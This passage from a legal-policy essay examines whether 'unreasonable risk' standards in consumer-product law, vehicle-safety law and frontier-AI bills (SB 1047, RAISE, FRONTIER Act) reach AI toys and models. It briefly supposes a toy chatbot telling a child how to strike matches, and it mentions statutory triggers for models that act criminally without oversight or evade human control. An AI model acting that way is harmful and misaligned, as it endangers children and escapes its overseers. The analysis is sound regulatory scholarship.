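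Even if the CPSC won that argument, it would have to predict how likely the injury was before it could issue a rule, as in the foam insulation case. Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, writes that researchers have very little data on AI toys. Nobody could currently tell a court how many children in 10,000 become ill from talking to one.

### A toy, a match and a burn

Physical injuries raise a different difficulty, causation. Suppose a five-year-old asks a talking toy bear where the matches are. The bear suggests a kitchen drawer and explains how to strike a match. The child follows the advice and is badly burned. The burn is a personal injury on any reading, and the bear is a consumer product, but whether the bear caused the burn remains in dispute.

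The best argument for leaving this outside the CPSC's power is that the match burned the child, while the bear's fur, battery and wiring all worked as they should. The bear supplied information, which the child could also have got from a cartoon or an older brother. Courts have long hesitated to treat information as a dangerous product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability law to a mushroom guide whose readers had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms. An agency that decides what a toy may say also comes close to regulating speech, which the First Amendment limits. Feldman made a related point when he said that the CPSC is "not a content regulator".

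On the other side, a talking bear is made to converse. Feldman's formula includes harm caused by a product's "operation", and this product operates by answering questions. He might reply that he meant only physical operation, but the CPSA contains neither his formula's limit nor this narrower one. Congress wrote of risks "associated with" a product, a looser connection than proximate cause. A risk can still be associated with the bear when the child plays a part in the accident. The Fifth Circuit held in the mower case that foreseeable misuse counts, and since the 1990s the CPSC has required cigarette lighters to be child-resistant because small children play with them. The agency also already considers words, since its rules on defects include faulty warnings and instructions.

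The second argument is better for this example. The bear composes its answer for a particular small child, and its maker sells it for children as young as three, whereas a mushroom guide has the same text for every reader and an adult chooses to rely on it. The lighter rule is an imperfect precedent because a lighter, unlike the bear, produces the flame itself. But a manufacturer can easily foresee that a young child will follow a trusted toy's directions, and foreseeability is usually central to proximate cause. Even a court that accepted Feldman's wording could find that the bear's operation caused the burn.

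The CPSC would next apply the balancing test. Suppose a burn of this kind costs $50,000 in treatment and suffering, and a better filter adds $1 to the price of each toy. The filter is then worth its cost if it prevents at least one burn per 50,000 toys sold. When injuries are severe and the software fix is cheap, even a very small probability of injury justifies the fix. The CPSC would still need evidence that the probability was that high, which PIRG's transcripts do not provide.

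Feldman's statement that the agency knows of no injuries deserves some weight, but less than it seems to. The CPSC draws much of its injury data from hospital emergency rooms. If a child is burned after a toy bear explains how to light matches, the nurse will probably record the matches and may never hear about the bear. A company's duty to report can also begin before anyone is hurt, although Feldman mentioned it only for companies that "receive reports of harm". A company that received only a transcript of such a conversation might have to report it, if the CPSC treated the conversation as part of the product's operation.

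### Software sold without a device

The CPSA defines a "consumer product" as an article or a component of one. The program on a chip inside a toy easily counts as a component, which fits what the staff wrote in 2021. Many toys, however, only send the child's words over the internet to a language model in a data center and play back the reply. The toy maker pays another company for access to that model. The model is arguably a component, since the toy cannot hold a conversation without it, but it could also be seen as a service the toy connects to, much as a radio station is separate from a radio. The CPSA does not make clear which view is right. The agency could require the toy maker to fix or withdraw the toy in either case, but if the model is a component, the company that built it might be a manufacturer under the Act.

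A chatbot that people download or use on a website fits the definition less easily. "Article" ordinarily suggests a thing one can hold. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things, not digital files. That case concerned a different law, but a court would probably find its reasoning persuasive.

Supporters of a wider definition can point to the purpose of the CPSA and to recent tort cases. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Tort law and the CPSA share the logic of the balancing test but can define "product" differently. Unless Congress changes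 the CPSA's wording, the CPSC most likely has no authority over software sold on its own or over most uses of advanced AI models.

### Bans that need no finding of risk

Several legislators have avoided these disputes. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, wrote the AI Children's Toy Safety Act, which would prohibit any children's toy or child care article that incorporates an AI chatbot, starting 180 days after enactment. Selling such a toy would violate section 19 of the CPSA, which lists prohibited acts (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The CPSC would have to prove only that the product was a toy and contained a chatbot, with no evidence needed on probability, severity or cost. Psychological harm would no longer be a jurisdictional problem. Moore's stated reasons, in *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026), were privacy, addictive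 engagement and explicit content, most of which Feldman had placed outside the agency's mandate.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the ban would treat all chatbot toys alike, so a carefully limited toy for practicing Spanish would be as illegal as Kumma. The bill has not advanced far. The official print, *H.R. 8382* (2026), records its introduction on April 20 and its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The tracking service PolicyRisk, in *Ban AI Chatbots in Children's Toys*, listed one cosponsor and no roll-call votes.

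A Senate bill with a similar name, the *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026), is instead meant to give families, pediatricians and policymakers independent evidence about chatbot toys. Tammy Duckworth and Lisa Murkowski introduced it on July 29. The Commerce Committee approved it on August 5, according to the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026).

States have moved faster, and California and New York have enacted temporary bans. Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act would have regulated the toys without banning them, with continuing oversight so that the rules could change with the technology. Pluribus News reported in *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* that the bill died in the legislature.

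California's governor signed SB 867 on September 10, 2026. Until January 1, 2031, it prohibits the manufacture and sale of toys for children under 16 that include a "companion chatbot". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines one as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The legislature was more concerned with emotional attachment than with physical injuries such as burns. A toy that answered questions about matches but kept no record of past conversations might fall outside the ban.

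New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year moratorium on chatbot toys on November 24, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. It takes effect 90 days after signing, too late for the holiday season, according to *New York’s chatbot-toy ban leaves holiday shoppers with a decision to make* (2026).

Hinduja objects that a sales ban will leave researchers in 2031 knowing about as little as they do now. He also argues that the Kumma episode shows public scrutiny works, because the maker acted once PIRG published its results. His objection to the ban is a good one, especially under a legal standard that depends on evidence of how likely injury is. His argument about scrutiny is less convincing, because a private charity found the problem after the bear was on sale, and a year later its testers found another toy with similar faults. The Duckworth bill would address the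 lack of evidence more directly than either a ban or reliance on volunteers.

The CPSC is better placed to act than it was in February. Consumer Reports' *CR letter to CPSC on Sensory Gel Squishy Toys* is addressed to Feldman and two new commissioners, Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze, so by August 2026 the agency had three members and could vote on rules as a body. It is also hiring specialists in AI and data science, though Feldman said they would mainly improve injury tracking and the targeting of imports. He measures success by the unsafe products kept off the market, and Arnold & Porter's *Feldman’s Enforcement-First Message* (2026) notes the shift away from counting new regulations.

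For toys, this policy is a bigger obstacle than the law. Congress made the industry's toy standard mandatory in 2008 and told the CPSC to adopt stricter rules where they would further reduce the risk of injury. The CPSC can adopt such a rule without finding that the risk is unreasonable, and the rule is not subject to the substantial evidence test. The CPSC could use this power to require chatbot toys to refuse questions about matches and knives, if it accepted that a burn caused by bad advice is an injury associated with the toy.

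### Driving software

Regulators have had much less trouble with AI that steers a car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces a 1966 law that requires vehicles to protect the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from their design, construction or performance. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with its Full Self-Driving Beta software, which could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. NHTSA had concluded that the software created an unreasonable risk because it did not follow traffic laws well enough. Tesla disagreed but fixed the cars with a software update. Its recall report listed 18 warranty claims and no known injuries or deaths. In May 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 1,212 driverless cars whose software could fail to avoid chains, gates and similar barriers. Its cars had hit such barriers 16 times since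 2022, with no injuries.

NHTSA could act in both cases without waiting for a casualty, partly because Congress had written "accidents" into the definition and made the vehicle's performance the subject of the law. The facts are also easier to establish for a car than for a talking toy. A car that runs a stop sign breaks an accepted rule, and engineers can replay the sensor data, repeat the maneuver and calculate the failures per mile. If the car hits someone, the software has moved the object that caused the injury. A talking toy's effect depends on what a child decides to do, often in a bedroom with no witness. No comparable rules exist for conversations with five-year-olds, and the CPSC has no count of them.

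## Bills to bar AI models that pose an "unreasonable risk"

The CPSC can act on a toy with a chatbot inside it, but no product safety regulator has clear authority over the models themselves. Legislators in California and New York tried to fill that gap for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both states' bills prohibited a developer from releasing such a model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or very costly damage.

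### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and at least $100 million of computing power to train. A developer could not use or release one if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The sponsors' walkthrough, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, lists the harms that counted:

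a. mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;

b. at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, carried out with precise instructions from a model;

c. at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human;

d. other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources. In most cases, it also did not count if an attacker could have caused it just as easily without the developer's model.

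In addition to the ban on release, the bill required developers to test a model before releasing it and to take "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards. Until August 2024 it had required "reasonable assurance" instead. Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener made the change because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. The amended text also listed factors for judging a developer's care, such as the quality of its safety protocol and how well it had investigated the risks.

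Assurance would have required a developer to have good grounds for confidence that its safeguards worked, whereas care concerns only the developer's conduct, and a careful developer can still be wrong. The ban on release depended on the danger that remained despite the safeguards. Suppose a developer tries every known safeguard, but its tests still show that the model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. The developer has taken reasonable care over the safeguards, but it would break the ban by releasing the model. In an ordinary negligence case, the duty of care would probably forbid the release too, because it is careless to release something you know to be that dangerous.

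### A nearly circular definition

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes an unreasonable risk as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This is nearly circular, since it adds only that a reasonable person's judgment is the test. It gives no probability and does not mention the cost of precautions or the benefits of the model.

The idea of the reasonable person comes from negligence law, where courts ask whether someone took the precautions a sensible person would have taken. American judges often decide this with a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which uses the same arithmetic as the CPSC's balancing test. A court applying SB 1047 might therefore have weighed the same factors as the CPSC.

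SB 1047's procedure would have been very different from the CPSA's. Under the CPSA, an agency writes a rule that sets out what manufacturers must do. SB 1047 gave no agency the job of making findings about models or setting safety limits for them. The developer would have had to judge its own model before release, and a court might have judged it again later, possibly after a disaster. Unlike the CPSA, which makes the CPSC consider lighter measures, the bill imposed no such duty. Unlike TSCA since 2016, it did not exclude costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

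The nearest equivalent in the older laws is the duty to report under section 15(b) of the CPSA, which also makes a firm decide whether its own product poses an unreasonable risk. But a firm that is unsure can report to the CPSC and continue selling, whereas SB 1047 would have required a developer that judged the risk unreasonable to keep its model off the market.

### Who would have enforced SB 1047

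Early versions of the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Wiener removed it in August 2024 after complaints about bureaucracy. The amended bill gave a few of its tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, writing binding rules for auditors and issuing voluntary guidance for developers. A nine-member board would have had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance.

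Only California's attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the ban. The amendments limited fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The final text capped a first fine at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. That is far less than a $500 million harm, though a court could also have awarded damages. The attorney general could have asked for an injunction before any harm occurred, but Calvin notes that California courts grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

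Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, and missed smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He did not reject the idea of an unreasonable risk. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents but does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

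### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar course, except that its ban became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026.

| | Text signed in December 2025 | Text as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | A large developer may not deploy a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None |
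| Harm in question | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The 90 days ended in the third week of March 2026, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week before the amendment removed it. It had no practical effect, since the state is not known to have enforced it and the amendment delayed the whole Act until 2027.

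The amended Act replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to harm on the scale in the table's last column. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The term now determines what a developer must disclose, so a company could report that its new model poses a catastrophic risk and release it anyway if its own framework allowed this.

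### Vagueness and the limits of disclosure

Opponents of a release ban object that "unreasonable risk" is too vague to obey. They say two developers with identical test results could reach opposite conclusions, and neither would learn who was right until a judge ruled. A cautious company might hold back a useful model, and a reckless one could find an expert to call the risk reasonable.

This objection is weak as a constitutional argument. Businesses already have a duty to take reasonable care, and in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal antitrust law, under which guilt depended on whether a restraint of trade was unreasonable. The practical complaint is stronger. Drivers and surgeons know roughly what reasonable care requires because courts have decided thousands of cases about them. Courts have decided almost no such cases about frontier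 models, and nobody wants to rely on mass-casualty events to produce the precedents.

Supporters of a ban reply that disclosure rules alone do little to constrain a firm, since each developer writes its own framework and chooses its own risk thresholds. Under California's SB 53, a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others argued that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They asked for mandatory standards set by the government and for independent audits.

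Disclosure does constrain companies somewhat, because a company that must follow its published framework can get into legal trouble for ignoring it. But the supporters are right that a firm can keep every promise and still release a dangerous model. The vagueness of a ban is also easier to fix than either side usually suggests. An agency could make clear what developers must do by issuing specific rules, as the CPSC did for mower blades, but neither state gave an agency that power over models.

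### The FRONTIER Act

Several 2026 federal bills would let the government stop a particular AI model, but most use a trigger worded differently from "unreasonable risk." The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-lead. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The July text does not contain the phrase "unreasonable risk."

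Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model after finding that its development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". "Imminent" means present or impending. "Catastrophic risk" has the same casualty and damage thresholds as in New York's amended law, and the harm must result from the model doing one of three things: helping someone develop a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading human control. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the bill sets no minimum probability.

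The Secretary decides alone, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security, and can act in stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but in federal contracting rules, where it is a standard for suspending a supplier, it means information sufficient to support a reasonable belief. A final order needs a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding each time. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day.

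The Secretary would face fewer constraints than the CPSC does. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, the looser test that Congress declined to apply to consumer safety rules in 1972. The Secretary would have to describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, but could halt the model even if one existed, and would not have to choose the least burdensome remedy. An estimate as weak as the one that failed in the foam insulation case might be enough to halt a model, at least for a few months.

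The bill's test for when the Secretary may issue an order does not mention costs. Unlike TSCA, which forbids the EPA to consider costs, the bill doesn't forbid the Secretary to consider them. But in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to read a cost test into a clean air standard that did not mention one. Since the bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order, a model's benefits could still influence whether the Secretary does so.

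The July text does include a balancing test elsewhere. The largest developers must hire a licensed private assessor to check that they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This term means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* lists the same term among the definitions in an earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. An assessor who finds that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

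This test resembles the consumer product test but requires a different comparison. The CPSC compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. An assessor under the FRONTIER Act would compare the model's total benefit with its total remaining risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it lacked a cheap safeguard.

A defined procedure also matters to developers, as a dispute over Anthropic's Fable model shows. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable because of a security vulnerability. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, criticized the department for improvising with powers never designed for frontier AI and for giving the company no due process. Under the July text, federal officials could halt a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency orders that the text would authorize.

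It would also stop states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. A ban on releasing dangerous models is not on that list, so the bill might have overridden laws like New York's current one while still allowing the ban that New York repealed.

### The December bills

By December 2026 Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's name on it, and there were two other new bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The paper describes the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

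Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues write that the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seems "unacceptably dangerous". Both phrases are descriptions of the bill, not its wording, and neither account mentions "unreasonable risk" or a comparison of costs.

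Government evaluators working inside the companies would provide the evidence by testing models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would also have to meet government safety standards, which would address much of the complaint about vagueness. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

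Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the assessments. This is similar to TSCA's treatment of new chemicals, which requires a company to wait for the EPA to make a finding. The published descriptions of the bill do not use "unreasonable risk" either, and they do not specify whether a model's benefits could count in favor of approval.

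Other proposals use different thresholds. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Capability is a much lower bar than unreasonable risk, since even a kitchen knife is capable of killing. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, combines a blocking power with a "duty of care" for AI companies, which brings back the negligence approach of SB 1047. The draft would also override state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill circulated by Anthropic is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

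### Proposals to copy the older laws

No scholar or institute appears to have published a detailed proposal to regulate frontier AI on the model of the CPSA or TSCA. Academics looking for a precedent have tended to choose drug regulation. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a federal agency that could require approval before the most dangerous algorithms go on sale. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed combining an agency with tort law, so that developers would face limited liability for certified systems and strict liability for uncertified ones.

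The preference for drug law is understandable, because a drug maker has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. The CPSC relies mostly on injury records, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened. TSCA's review of new chemicals avoids this problem and might be the more useful precedent of the two older laws. Legislators who borrowed it would still have to decide how sure the regulator must be that a model is safe.

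### Illustration: a $20 million safeguard

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a model that could cause a single harm costing $1 billion. A $20 million safeguard would remove that risk completely. Under the balancing test, the safeguard is worth its cost if the probability of the harm is above 2%, because 2% of $1 billion is $20 million.

Suppose that competent experts put the probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. At 0.1%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $1 million, a twentieth of its cost. At 10%, it prevents an expected loss of $100 million, five times its cost. The test then gives no clear answer, and averaging the estimates doesn't help because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of the two extremes is about 5%, which favors the safeguard, but the geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for estimates that differ by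 a factor of a hundred, is 1%, which weighs against it. More testing would settle the matter only if it moved the whole range above or below the break-even probability of 2%.

The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that the probability is above 2%, the regulator fails, and the developer releases the model without the safeguard. If the developer must instead show that it is below 2%, the developer also fails, and must pay for the safeguard or withhold the model.

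Suppose the harm is slightly more than $1 billion, so that it counts as catastrophic, and the model's expected benefits are $5 billion. Even at a probability of 10%, the expected loss is only about $100 million, so the benefits outweigh the risk by about 50 to 1. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable mitigation, the model would pass without the safeguard, even though every dollar spent on the safeguard at that probability would prevent five dollars of expected harm.
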